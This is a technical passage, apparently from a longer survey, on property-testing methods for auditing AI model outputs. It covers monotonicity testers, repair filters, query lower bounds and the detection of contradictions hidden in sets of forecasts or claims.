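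- **The error rate of g on the old labels.** With enough random labels, every function in C has nearly the same error rate on the test as in deployment. This includes functions that a developer chose after seeing the test, so old labels are safe to use for g, though they are not safe for the model itself.
- **The rate at which the model and g disagree.** Fresh inputs without labels are enough for this.

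The model's true error rate is at most the sum of the two. The estimate can be too high, but only by an amount that shrinks as the model gets closer to C. For an accuracy of α, the number of labels grows as the VC dimension of C divided by α². The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in C can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. It is d for parities of d bits.

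For parities, each input bit can have its own probability of being 1, anywhere from 10% to 90%, as long as the bits are independent. The evaluator needs on the order of d/α² labelled inputs and as many fresh unlabelled ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. A similar result holds for functions that depend on only k of their d features, if no input is more than twice as likely as under the uniform distribution.

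The parity result still holds when a share α of the labels is wrong. Talwar's evaluator runs efficiently, whereas researchers believe that learning a parity from such labels is computationally hard. Training a new model is therefore probably not a practical alternative, even with this many labels.

### Repairing outputs so that they obey a rule

Some rules don't determine the right answers, but one can still repair a model's outputs to satisfy them. Saks and Seshadhri, in *Local Property Reconstruction and Monotonicity*, define a filter that takes an input x, queries the model f, and returns a repaired output g(x). The function g must obey the rule everywhere and stay close to f. The filter is deterministic except for one short random string, which it reuses for every input, so it can repair answers one at a time, in any order, without remembering earlier ones.

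One way to repair a monotonicity violation is to swap its two outputs. In the three-bit majority function with its output at 111 changed to 0, the inputs 011 and 111 form a violation. Swapping their outputs gives 0 at 011 and 1 at 111, which makes the function monotone. The swap changes two outputs, although restoring the output at 111 alone would have been enough.

Lange, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Properly learning monotone functions via local correction*, prove that repairing a function f by swapping outputs changes at most twice as many outputs as necessary. Each swap exchanges the outputs of a lower input with output 1 and a higher input with output 0. On these two inputs, a monotone function q can output 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 1. In the first two cases, f disagrees with q on one input before the swap and one after it. In the third, the swap reduces the disagreements from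 two to none. Swaps therefore never increase the distance to q. If q is the nearest monotone function and f is within ε of it, the repaired function is also within ε of q, and so within 2ε of f.

By the same argument, if the true answers are monotone, the repair cannot increase the number of wrong outputs. But it can move an error to a different input, as in the three-bit example, where the error moved from 111 to 011. If users send 011 more often than 111, they will see more errors after the repair.

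The filter repairs a large function in rounds. Each round swaps the function's values between distant inputs that form a violation, which halves the greatest distance at which violations remain. The filter calculates only the swaps that affect the requested answer, but for n yes-or-no features it still needs about n to the power √(n log(1/ε)) queries per answer, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Here ε is the share of inputs with extremely many or few 1s, which the filter handles separately. If that constant is 1, 40 features and ε = 1% require more than 10²¹ queries per answer, although the function has only about 10¹² inputs.

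Repairs take much less work when the inputs form a single ordered list, such as income levels. *Property-preserving data reconstruction*, by Ailon, Chazelle, Comandur and Liu, gives a filter that takes on the order of log² n · log log n steps per answer for a list of length n. For a million levels, that is about 1,700 steps, ignoring constants. With d numerical features, *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity* (2020) needs about (log(d/ε))ᵈ queries per answer, where ε bounds the loss in the function's average value from rounding inputs to a grid. For two features and ε = 1%, that is about 60 queries, compared with 40,000 for querying the whole grid. For ten features and the same ε, it is about ten billion.

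Comparing a function with its repaired version also gives a tolerant test. With the swapping filter, the test can distinguish functions within 0.49ε of monotone from those that are ε-far. *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2023) removes this gap of about a factor of two by estimating the distance to monotonicity to within about ε. It uses only random inputs, but their number still grows exponentially in √n/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

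A filter is most useful when a single violation can do harm. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) considers a database that lets outsiders submit programs and returns their results with random noise added. If one person's record can change a program's result by at most 1, noise of about that size hides the record. A dishonest client could submit a program that outputs 0 if a certain person is healthy and 10 if that person is ill, and the noisy result would reveal which. A tester might accept a program that does this on only a tiny share of datasets, but the real dataset could be one of them. A filter repairs the program so that, with high probability, no single record can change any result by more than 1.

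Such repairs are practical only when the outputs have a small range. If the outputs lie between 0 and r, the number of queries grows roughly as dʳ for d yes-or-no records, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Lange and colleagues prove that this dependence on r is nearly the best possible. When r is as large as d, the number of queries is exponential in d.

### Why most language tasks cannot be corrected this way

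Monotonicity constrains a function too little for a few labels to determine the right answers. About 138 billion 40-bit strings have exactly twenty 1s. None of them can be turned into another by only changing 0s to 1s, so a monotone function can have any pattern of outputs on them. The VC dimension of the class of monotone functions on 40 bits is therefore at least this number, and Talwar's method would need at least as many labels, even if the filter needed no queries.

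Self-correction requires a class of functions small enough that a few labels identify the right one. The answers to random questions must also determine the answer to any given question. The arithmetic tasks that suit the linearity test meet both conditions, but summarizing a document, giving legal advice and forecasting an election do not.

Even strict consistency rules for forecasts usually don't provide a corrector. Under the negation rule, one minus the forecast for the opposite event gives a second estimate of an event's probability. But this is the only other estimate the rule provides, whereas a corrector for linear functions can query many random pairs and take the majority answer. Both forecasts also depend on the same facts, so a model that lacks those facts will probably be wrong on both.

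For such tasks, an evaluator needs fresh labels or outputs that can be checked directly. Talwar suggests that a model could produce such outputs, for example by writing its mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

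## Testing monotonicity when inputs have many features

People often want models to obey monotonicity, even though it doesn't determine most of the right answers and so an auditor can't use it to correct a model. For example, adding an offence to a defendant's record should never turn a refusal of bail into an approval. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on this rule with the records of 1,560 real defendants. For each record, they wrote five variants that were more serious and five that were less serious by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. For 78 defendants, or 5%, the model's answer moved in the wrong direction. Only ten of these cases were reversals between granting and refusing bail. In the others, the model answered "undecided" for one of the two records.

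That model is long obsolete. The 5% is also a share of defendants rather than comparisons, so with ten comparisons per defendant, the violation rate could have been as low as 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues think the count was low because each record had only a few features, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple, mostly consistent rule. A full case file has many more features, which make the rule harder to test.

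### Comparing inputs that differ in one feature

Suppose each input consists of n features, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, such as whether a record contains a certain offence. The output is 1 for refusing bail and 0 for granting it. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has n neighbours, which differ from it in one feature, so there are n2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs. The model is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output.

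The edge tester, which Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced in 1998, draws random neighbouring pairs and rejects the function if it finds a violation. It works because a function that is ε-far from monotone violates monotonicity on at least an ε/n fraction of neighbouring pairs. Roughgarden proves this by repairing the function one feature at a time and counting the changes.

The repair first swaps the two outputs of every violating pair that differs in feature 1. No two of these pairs share an input, so the swaps remove every violation in feature 1. The repair then does the same for feature 2, and so on up to feature n.

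This produces a monotone function only if the swaps for one feature, i, never add violations in another feature, j. The outputs for four inputs that differ only in these two features can be arranged in a square, with j = 0 in the top row, j = 1 in the bottom row, i = 0 on the left and i = 1 on the right. The swaps for feature i sort each row so that any 0 is to the left of any 1. A violation in feature j is a column with a 1 above a 0. If the top row has p 1s and the bottom row has q, at most q of the upper 1s can have a 1 below them, so at least p − q columns are violations before the swaps. After the swaps, the 1s in both rows line up on the right, so exactly p − q columns are violations, or none if q is larger. The swaps therefore never increase the number of violations in feature j.

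Let V be the number of violating pairs in the original function. When the repair reaches a feature, that feature has no more violating pairs than it had at the start. Each swap changes two outputs, so the whole repair changes at most 2V outputs. If the function is ε-far from monotone, any repair must change at least ε2ⁿ outputs, so V is at least ε2ⁿ⁻¹. There are n2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs, so the fraction that are violating is at least ε/n.

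About 3n/ε random pairs are therefore enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation. With 100 features and ε = 1%, that is 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 queries.

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the kind of error the model makes. Suppose a model treats one of the 100 features backwards on 2% of records and makes no other mistakes. Its distance from monotone is 1%, because half of the outputs on those records must change. Only one neighbouring pair in 5,000 is a violation, so the auditor needs about 15,000 pairs. If 1% of the outputs are wrong at random instead, each wrong output typically conflicts with about half of its neighbours. The violation rate is then about 1%, and 300 pairs are enough. An auditor who suspects a particular feature can compare only pairs that differ in it, which takes about 150 pairs in the first example.

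### Changing many features at once

For 15 years, no one improved on a bound of order n/ε. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri reduced the dependence on n to about n^(7/8) in 2013, and Khot, Minzer and Safra reduced the bound to about √n/ε² in 2015, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their tester draws a random input, changes a random selection of its 0s to 1s, and compares the outputs for the original and changed inputs.

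Suppose a function of 10,000 features outputs the opposite of the first feature. A random neighbouring pair differs in that feature with probability 1/10,000. If the tester instead changes 100 of the roughly 5,000 zeros in a random input to ones, the first feature is among them with probability about 1%, which is 100 times as high.

Changing thousands of features at once can miss violations. About 95% of all inputs have between 4,900 and 5,100 1s, so a function could output 1 on every input with more than 5,200 1s without much changing its distance from monotone. Changing thousands of 0s to 1s in a typical input would then always give an output of 1 and never reveal a violation. The output can also fall and rise again between the two inputs, so the tester sees no difference.

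The analysis first deals with functions whose output changes often between neighbours. For each feature, the share of pairs on which the output rises minus the share on which it falls is, apart from its sign, one of the function's Fourier coefficients. The squares of these n coefficients add up to at most 1, so the coefficients add up to at most √n. Suppose the average input has a different output from 3√n of its neighbours. Rises can outnumber falls by at most √n, so at least √n of these differences are falls, and a random neighbouring pair is a violation with probability at least 1/√n. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (2026) traces this use of Fourier coefficients to Khot, Minzer and Safra.

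For the remaining functions, one random step changes the output with probability at most 3/√n, so the output usually stays the same over many steps. For an input with output 1, let s be the number of features whose change from 0 to 1 would lower the output. For other inputs, let s be 0. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved that if the function is ε-far from monotone, the average of √s over all inputs is at least about ε. *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2024) describes inequalities of this type as crucial to the best monotonicity testers.

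To see how the inequality leads to the bound, suppose that a share μ of inputs have the same positive s and the rest have s = 0, so μ√s is at least about ε. The tester changes about μ√n features, few enough that the other changes probably don't affect the output. It has probability μ of starting from an input with positive s, and then probability about μ√n × s/n of changing one of the s features. The product of these probabilities is μ²s/√n, which is at least about ε²/√n, so about √n/ε² attempts are enough.

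This bound is not always smaller than the older one. The table compares them without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Features (n) | Distance (ε) | Edge tester: n/ε | Khot, Minzer and Safra: √n/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 20% | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The newer bound is smaller only when ε is greater than 1/√n, so it helps when violations are common. If making a capable model monotone would require changing its output on one in a million inputs, the newer bound is smaller only with more than a trillion features.

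### Why adaptive testers cannot do much better

Although the tester of Khot, Minzer and Safra is non-adaptive, adaptive testers can't improve much on its √n queries. Belovs and Blais showed in 2016 that adaptive testers need about n^(1/4) queries, and Chen, Waingarten and Xie raised this to about n^(1/3) in 2017. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap to √n in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*. For any c > 0, they give a distance at which every tester needs at least about n^(1/2 − c) queries.

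All three proofs apply Yao's principle to random monotone functions and random non-monotone ones that a tester needs many queries to tell apart. The earliest construction uses 2^√n random lists of √n features each. An input satisfies a list if all the features on it are 1, and each list defines a region of inputs that satisfy only that list. An input with half its features at 1 satisfies one list on average and belongs to a region with probability about 37%. Inputs that satisfy no list have output 0, and inputs that satisfy several have output 1. The outputs are also fixed for inputs with unusually many or few 1s.

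Each region has its own secret feature. In the monotone functions, the output in a region equals the secret feature. The non-monotone functions output the opposite value, so changing the secret feature from 0 to 1 lowers the output. To tell the two kinds of function apart, a tester must query two inputs in the same region that differ in that region's secret feature.

With 10,000 features, each list contains 100 features. Changing many more than 100 features from 1 to 0 would almost certainly change a listed one and take the input out of the region, while changing many more than 100 from 0 to 1 would produce an input whose output is fixed. Each query can therefore try only about 100 features, which suggests that a tester needs about 100 queries.

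A faster tester starts with about ten queries that each change 100 of the 1s to 0s. From the queries that stay in the region, it identifies about 1,000 features that are not on the list. It can then change 1,000 of the 0s to 1s in a single query, keeping the number of 1s steady by switching off the features it has identified. About ten such queries cover all 10,000 features, so this construction can't give a lower bound above about n^(1/4).

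Chen, Waingarten and Xie made this harder by giving each region a second list, of features that must all be 0. A tester can still succeed with about n^(1/3) queries, and adding more lists does not by itself increase the number needed. Once the tester has found some features that are safe to change, it can change them in many regions, with a new chance of hitting a secret feature in each one.

Chen and colleagues removed this advantage by using the same secret feature in every region. In each region, the output of their non-monotone functions is either the secret feature or its opposite, at random, while the output of their monotone functions is always 0 or always 1. Changing the same features in another region gives no new information, so the tester must try a sizeable share of all n features. The lower bound is about n^(1/3) with two lists per region, n^0.4 with four and n^0.48 with 24.

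Extra lists leave fewer inputs in the regions, so the non-monotone functions get closer to monotone as the bound improves. Minzer (2025) solved this problem in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* by combining many copies of a function into a larger one. The larger function is monotone if the original is, and it is almost always at least a fixed distance from monotone if the original is at least ε away, even when ε is small. The lower bound of almost √n therefore holds at a fixed distance too.

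These results describe how the number of queries grows with the number of features, and they don't rule out a practical audit. With 100 features, √n is only 10, while testing in general takes on the order of 1/ε queries, and 1/ε is already 100 at ε = 1%. The results do show that choosing queries adaptively can't greatly reduce the number needed in the worst case. The same construction raises the lower bound for relative-error testing, which suits rare outputs, to almost log N, where N is the number of inputs with output 1.

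Adaptive queries do help with a related rule called unateness. A function is unate if each feature can move the output in only one direction. The tester doesn't know which direction that is for each feature. Non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need about n queries, while the best adaptive tester needs about n^(2/3).

### Models that output probabilities

When a model outputs a probability or a score, comparing inputs that differ in many features no longer has an advantage, because the number of queries must grow in proportion to n. Blais, Brody and Matulef proved this in 2012 using communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something that depends on what each of them knows. Roughgarden presents the argument.

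Alice has a set A of features and Bob has a set B. They know that the sets share at most one feature, and they want to find out whether they share one. By a known theorem, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they may use randomness and be wrong a third of the time. A monotonicity tester that makes few queries would let them find out with fewer bits.

For an input whose 1s form the set S, define

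h(S) = 2|S| + (−1)^|S∩A| + (−1)^|S∩B|.

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The second term is 1 if S contains an even number of features from A and −1 if it contains an odd number. The third term is defined the same way for B.

If A and B have no feature in common, h is monotone. Adding a feature to S raises the first term by 2. The feature belongs to at most one of the two sets, so at most one of the other terms changes, and it can fall by at most 2.

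If A and B share feature i, adding i to S changes both terms. When both are 1 beforehand, h changes by 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which violates monotonicity. For example, if A = {1, 3} and B = {3, 4}, h is 2 for the empty set but 0 for {3}. Both terms are 1 for at least a quarter of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that do not contain i. The resulting violating pairs share no inputs, so the distance of h from monotone is at least 1/8.

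Alice and Bob can now run the tester on h together, using the same random choices. For each query S, Alice tells Bob whether S contains an even or odd number of features from A, and Bob does the same for B, so both can calculate h(S). A tester that makes q queries settles their question with 2q bits, so q must be at least proportional to n. This bound also holds for adaptive testers, because Alice and Bob both know every answer before the next query. The method works for other rules too. If the two people need c bits to solve their problem and answering each query takes d bits, the tester needs at least c/d queries.

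The function h can take more than n different values, but nearly all of its outputs lie within a few √n of n. Replacing the rest with the nearest value in that range hardly changes the argument, so on the order of √n distinct values are enough. Whole percentages provide 101 values, which is enough for a few hundred features.

The edge tester nearly matches this lower bound. For a function with R output values, Roughgarden shows that the violation rate is at least about ε/(n log₂ R). If the outputs are percentages, with 100 features and ε = 1%, then 210,000 random pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation, compared with 30,000 for yes-or-no outputs.

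An auditor may not need this many queries. The output of h never falls by more than two steps, or two percentage points if each step is one point, so the lower bound doesn't apply to testers that look only for larger falls. If the model's probability matters only because a court refuses bail above a certain risk, the auditor can test the yes-or-no decision instead, though this misses falls that don't cross the threshold.

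Changing many features at once is also useless when the rule compares only inputs that differ in one feature. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies auctions whose workings the bidders cannot see. Roger Myerson proved that suitable payments can make honest bidding the best strategy exactly when raising your own bid, with the others fixed, never reduces what you win. If two bids rise together, either bidder may win less without breaking this rule. With n bidders, even adaptive testers need about n/ε queries, and a version of the edge tester achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

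### Testing on the records that occur in use

These results for yes-or-no features use uniform distance, which gives most of the weight to unrealistic records. With 40 possible offences, fewer than one in a million combinations contain five or fewer offences.

Measuring distance under the deployment distribution would solve this problem, but it makes monotonicity far harder to test. Halevy and Kushilevitz proved that if the tester can access the distribution only by sampling from it, the number of queries must grow exponentially with n. Glasner and Servedio note in *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions* (2009) that low-degree polynomials, like linear functions, don't require exponentially many queries.

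Violations can be hard to find because they can involve inputs that are far apart. Suppose the records that occur in use form pairs. In each pair, the model refuses bail for one record but grants it for a much longer record that includes all the same offences. If all records are equally common, the distance from monotone is at least 1/2, because at least one output in each pair must change. But with exponentially many pairs, a small sample is unlikely to contain both records of any pair. Adding offences to the shorter record is also unlikely to lead towards the longer one, because there are exponentially many ways to add them, and the model's outputs can be consistent for nearly all of the resulting records.

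Checking first that the distribution is uniform does not help, because that also takes exponentially many samples. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a tester to abstain when it cannot handle the distribution. With this option, the number of queries needed to test whether a function is a conjunction no longer depends on n. For monotonicity, non-adaptive testers that must give a verdict when the distribution is uniform still need a number of queries exponential in about n^(1/4). If the auditor knows that the features are independent, about √n queries are enough, but offences on a criminal record are not independent.

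An auditor can still draw real records, add one random offence to each, and estimate how often the addition violates monotonicity by helping the defendant. A low rate does not show that the model is close to monotone under the deployment distribution.

### What counts as a feature in a text

For text inputs, n depends on how the auditor writes them, because text has no built-in division into yes-or-no features. The bail experiment used a fixed prompt with seven blanks, for the defendant's sex and age, the charge and its class, and three counts of earlier offences. With a prompt like this, the features are the blanks that the rule covers, and the result applies only to texts made by filling in the same prompt.

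An auditor could also write a case file with n optional sentences, each adding one fact. This gives 2ⁿ possible texts, and adding a sentence corresponds to changing a 0 to a 1. But one sentence can change the meaning of another. A previous conviction counts against a defendant unless another sentence adds that a court later overturned it. The rule applies without exception only if each added fact makes the case more serious whatever else the file contains.

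The number of bits in a text is not a useful value for n. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17,000 bits to store, but changing one of those bits from 0 to 1 replaces a token with an unrelated one. This doesn't make the case more serious, so there is no reason to require the model to be monotone in these bits.

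Even without features, an auditor can rank some texts as more serious than others and test whether the model's outputs follow that order. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) considers arbitrary orders on N inputs, for which the standard tester takes about √(N/ε) queries and non-adaptive testers can't do much better in the worst case. With ε = 1%, that is about 10,000 queries for a million case files and about 10²⁵¹ for all possible texts of 100 tokens.

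## Contradictions that no small set of answers reveals

A function that breaks monotonicity does so on some pair of inputs, so two answers are enough to prove the violation. The negation check on forecasts also compares two answers. But a set of answers can be inconsistent even when every small subset of it is consistent. An auditor who checks only a few answers at a time will then never find the contradiction.

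### Three events and longer cycles

Suppose a model gives each of three parties, the Greens, the Liberals and the Socialists, a 50% chance of joining the next government. For each pair of parties, it also gives a 100% chance that exactly one of the two will join. Any two of these pairwise forecasts are consistent. For example, the two that involve the Liberals both hold if the Liberals join alone, or if the other two parties join without them. Giving each of these outcomes a 50% chance also matches the single-party forecasts. But the three pairwise forecasts cannot all hold, because each party is either in or out, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome.

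The outcomes can differ in at most two of the three pairs, so the probabilities of a difference can add up to at most 200%. The model's add up to 300%. Even forecasts of 70% for each pair would be inconsistent, because they add up to 210%, although any two of them are consistent with each other.

The same contradiction can involve any odd number of events. Suppose n events are arranged in a circle, and the model is certain that exactly one of any two neighbours will happen. Any n − 1 of these statements can be true together, because the events can alternate between happening and not happening. The n statements can't all be true, because the alternation would have to return to its starting point after an odd number of changes. With 101 events, a checker that rejects only when it has proof of a contradiction therefore has to read all 101 statements before rejecting.

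*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a more general version, in which each statement is either that two neighbours have the same outcome or that they have different outcomes. The set is consistent exactly when the number of "different" statements is even. Switching any one statement to the other kind therefore changes whether the set is consistent, so reading all but one of the statements gives no information about whether it is.

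These cycles are nevertheless close to consistent. Changing one statement from "different" to "same" repairs the cycle, so with 101 events the distance is about 1% of the statements. Lowering each forecast of a difference from 100% to about 99% would also repair it. With three events, each forecast would have to fall to 67%.

Combining many separate cycles does not produce a large hidden contradiction either. Suppose a model's statements form cycles of length L, and a share s of the cycles are inconsistent. The distance ε is then s/L. A tester that reads whole cycles needs about 3/s of them for a 95% chance of finding a bad one, which is 3L/s = 3/ε statements. Random search needs the same number for any violation of that size. A contradiction can be both large and well hidden only if the constraints overlap.

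### Answers that are far from consistent but fit locally

*A Linear Lower Bound on the Query Complexity of Property Testing Algorithms* (Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, 2002) constructs such contradictions from questions that each ask whether an odd or even number of three events will happen. One model has a fixed list of which of n events will happen, and answers every question from that list. A second model has a fixed but random answer to every question.

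If there are 70 questions per event, the second model is very far from consistent. For any one list of events, the probability that at least 60% of the random answers match it is at most e^(−0.7n). There are 2ⁿ lists, or about e^(0.693n), so for 1,000 events the chance that any list matches at least 60% of the answers is at most about 0.1%. More than 40% of the answers would almost certainly have to change to make the model consistent.

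Suppose a model is asked whether an odd or even number of events happen in each of the groups ABC, ABD, CEF and DEF. Each of the six events appears in exactly two questions, so the number of "odd" answers must be even. If the model answers "odd" exactly once, its four answers contradict each other, although any three of them are consistent. Parity answers can contradict each other only if they include a group of questions in which every event appears an even number of times. Each event in such a group therefore appears at least twice. Since R questions about three events each have 3R appearances in total, the group mentions at most 1.5R different events.

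Small groups of random questions almost never overlap this much. When each question draws its events from a large pool, R questions usually mention close to 3R different events. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that one can choose the questions so that no group of up to δn questions can produce a contradiction, where δ is a positive constant that depends on the number of questions per event. If the first model's list is random, its answers to any δn of these questions are independent coin flips, like the second model's. By Yao's principle, every tester therefore needs at least δn queries, even if it is adaptive and has two-sided error.

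The constant need not be tiny. With two questions per event, about 11% of random answers would have to change to become consistent. Robert Gallager's calculations from the 1960s, for error-correcting codes of the same form, imply that the smallest group of answers that can produce a contradiction typically covers about 2.3% of the questions, or about 46,000 answers for a million events and two million questions. If each wrong answer could be recognized on its own, and 11% were wrong, 26 random queries would find one with 95% probability.

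Bogdanov and colleagues' main result concerns 3-colourability, the property that a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. Suppose a model outputs statements that certain pairs of talks at a three-day conference are on different days. Talks are the points, days are the colours, and each statement is a link. A random timetable makes a third of the statements false on average, so some timetable always makes at most a third of them false. For some sets of statements, no timetable does noticeably better, yet any group of up to δn talks has a valid timetable.

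The proof again relies on sparse random links. In a suitable random network, every small group of talks has fewer than 1.5 links per talk, so some talk has at most two links to others in the group. We can set that talk aside, schedule the others, and then put it on a day that none of its partners occupies. The same argument applies to the others, since they form a smaller group. A tester with one-sided error must therefore read a number of links proportional to n. For testers with two-sided error, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, but only for networks at some smaller distance from 3-colourable.

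### Why asking about every pair helps

Both constructions need each event or talk to appear in only a limited number of questions. If the model answers a question about every pair of talks, and a share ε of the answers would have to change to make them consistent, a tester can draw a small random group of talks and ask about every pair within it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron showed that the number of queries then depends only on ε, and later work reduced it to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An auditor who can choose the questions should therefore ask many questions about each of a few events.

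*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that compare two emergency patients, or two homeless households, and pick the more urgent case. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no ranking fits all three preferences, although some ranking fits any two of them. When the model has compared every pair, an inconsistent set of preferences always contains a circular triad like this one. The shortest cycle cannot have more than three members, because the comparison between two members that are not neighbours would create a shorter cycle.

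The auditor does not have to go through the triples to count circular triads. If case i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads among n cases is

C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four cases with 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, this gives 4 − 3 = 1. If the model compares only a random tenth of all pairs, just one triple in a thousand has all three comparisons, and the remaining contradictions may be longer cycles that no triple reveals.

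### A three-answer proof that is hard to find

In the parity example, proving the contradiction takes many answers. *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* (Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova, 2005) shows that testing can require reading just as many even when three answers always suffice for a proof. The tester knows the full list of constraints in advance. Each constraint concerns at most three of the n answers, so every inconsistent set of answers breaks a constraint that can be checked by reading three of them. For some lists, however, the tester must read a fixed share of all n answers to find a broken constraint.

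The construction starts with somewhat longer constraints, each requiring an even number of yeses among a group of answers. Each answer appears in several constraints, chosen at random, and there are fewer constraints than answers. The hard cases satisfy every constraint except one.

Repairing a single broken constraint requires changing a fixed share of all the answers. Changing one answer in that constraint fixes it but breaks the other constraints that contain the same answer, and fixing those breaks still more. Because the constraints overlap at random, the changes spread through the whole system before they cancel out. The distance is therefore large, even though a randomly chosen constraint is almost never broken.

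In a random system, a tester can't save many queries by adding constraints together and checking the sum. Adding can remove some answers. If x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₃ + x₄ + x₅ must both be even, then so must x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅, and the tester no longer needs x₃. But Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that the sum of any sizeable share of the constraints still involves a number of answers proportional to n. With fewer queries, a tester covers only a small share of the constraints and will probably miss the broken one. Adaptive queries don't help, because the tester can't tell whether a parity constraint is more or less likely to hold until it has read every answer in it.

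They add answers for partial sums so that each constraint involves three answers. For example, "a + b + c + d is even" becomes "a + b + e is even" and "e + c + d is even", where e is the added answer.

Linearity is robust partly because its constraints are highly redundant. Each constraint on x, y and x + y follows from many others, so an error that breaks one breaks many. In the random system, no constraint follows from the rest, so a function can break one and satisfy all the others.

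The number of queries needed also depends on how many answers each constraint involves. If every constraint involves only two answers, as in "if A happens, B happens", a tester needs at most about √n queries. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* shows that the number of queries does not depend on n if each answer appears at most twice in the constraints. This is no longer true when answers can appear three times.

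These results also describe how the number of queries grows. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants in their proof. With those constants, the share of answers that a tester must read is below 10⁻²⁶, even before the proof shortens the constraints. So for rules of realistic size, the theorem does not rule out a test that needs few queries.

### When every answer is in hand

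After reading the answers, a tester must still work out whether they are consistent. For parity constraints this is easy, because a computer can solve the equations by elimination, as in school algebra. For three colours it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The number of answers read and the amount of computation needed to check them are largely independent, as the table shows.

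| Rule | Answers to read | Deciding exactly once all are known |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | order of 1/ε | fast |
| Sparse parity constraints | proportional to n | fast |
| Three colours, few links per point | proportional to n | NP-complete |
| Three colours, a question for every pair | depends only on ε | NP-complete |

Checking whether probabilities are consistent is also hard. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, study whether a single probability distribution can fit a set of statements such as "A happens or B does not", each with a stated probability. If every stated probability is 100%, the question is whether all the statements can be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Pitowsky proved in *Correlation polytopes* (1991) that the problem is still NP-complete when the probabilities are only for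 single events and for two events both happening. The three parties are a small case of this problem, with 50% for each party and 0% for each pair joining together.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of outcomes. De Finetti's test for a guaranteed profit leads to a linear program with one unknown for each combination. Twenty unrelated events have about a million combinations, which a computer can handle, while 50 have about a quadrillion. Consistency always has a short proof, because k forecasts that fit some distribution also fit one that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 combinations. A proof of inconsistency is a set of bets that wins in every combination, and checking that it does can take exponential time.

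Many practical cases are much easier. The 14 events in Andrews and Sarkar's test all depended on one stock's return, so only a few combinations could occur. An auditor can keep the calculation manageable by testing small groups of closely related events, but this misses contradictions between events in different groups.

### Finding contradictions among written claims

When a model's answers are ordinary text, auditors often use a second language model to judge whether the answers are consistent, which adds calls to this judge on top of the queries to the model under audit. He and colleagues calculate that checking every pair takes 435 calls for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. Pairwise checks miss every contradiction that only appears when three or more claims are combined, and checking all triples of 100 claims would take 161,700 calls. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of pairs would also report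 about 50 contradictions among 100 consistent claims.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, give an example with three claims: a family always vacations in the tropics in winter, its members enjoy skiing every winter, and they take only one vacation a year. They had a model write 320 such sets of three documents. Two expert annotators examined a random sample of 40 sets and found a contradiction in only 17. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. It may also mean that many of the sets were consistent, as the example would be if the family skied near home.

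QXR, a method from He and colleagues, searches for a minimal contradictory set, meaning a set of claims that contradict each other but would be consistent if any one were removed. It first has the judge check the whole set. If the set is inconsistent, QXR splits it in half and tests whether either half is inconsistent by itself. If neither is, the contradiction must involve claims from both, so QXR keeps one half fixed while it narrows down the other, then does the reverse. Finding a minimal set of k claims among N takes on the order of k log N calls to the judge. For three claims among 100, any method that always succeeds needs at least 18 yes-or-no answers, because there are 161,700 possible sets of three. QXR then deletes a claim from the contradictory set and repeats the search until the judge finds the remaining claims consistent.

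He and colleagues tested this on sets of about 30 claims. In sets built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, they planted two to six contradictions. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for the largest consistent subset, it kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. QXR, with the same model as judge, kept 97%. On a second dataset, FEVER, QXR kept more valid claims with six of the seven models, but Opus 4.6 did slightly better without it.

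The guarantees for QXR assume that the judge never errs and that adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it look consistent. If the judge fails to detect a contradiction in the full set, the search stops after one call. QXR therefore locates only contradictions that the judge can already detect, so it would not help with a long cycle that the judge cannot detect. The VitaminC results do not test this, because every planted contradiction in them is between two claims.

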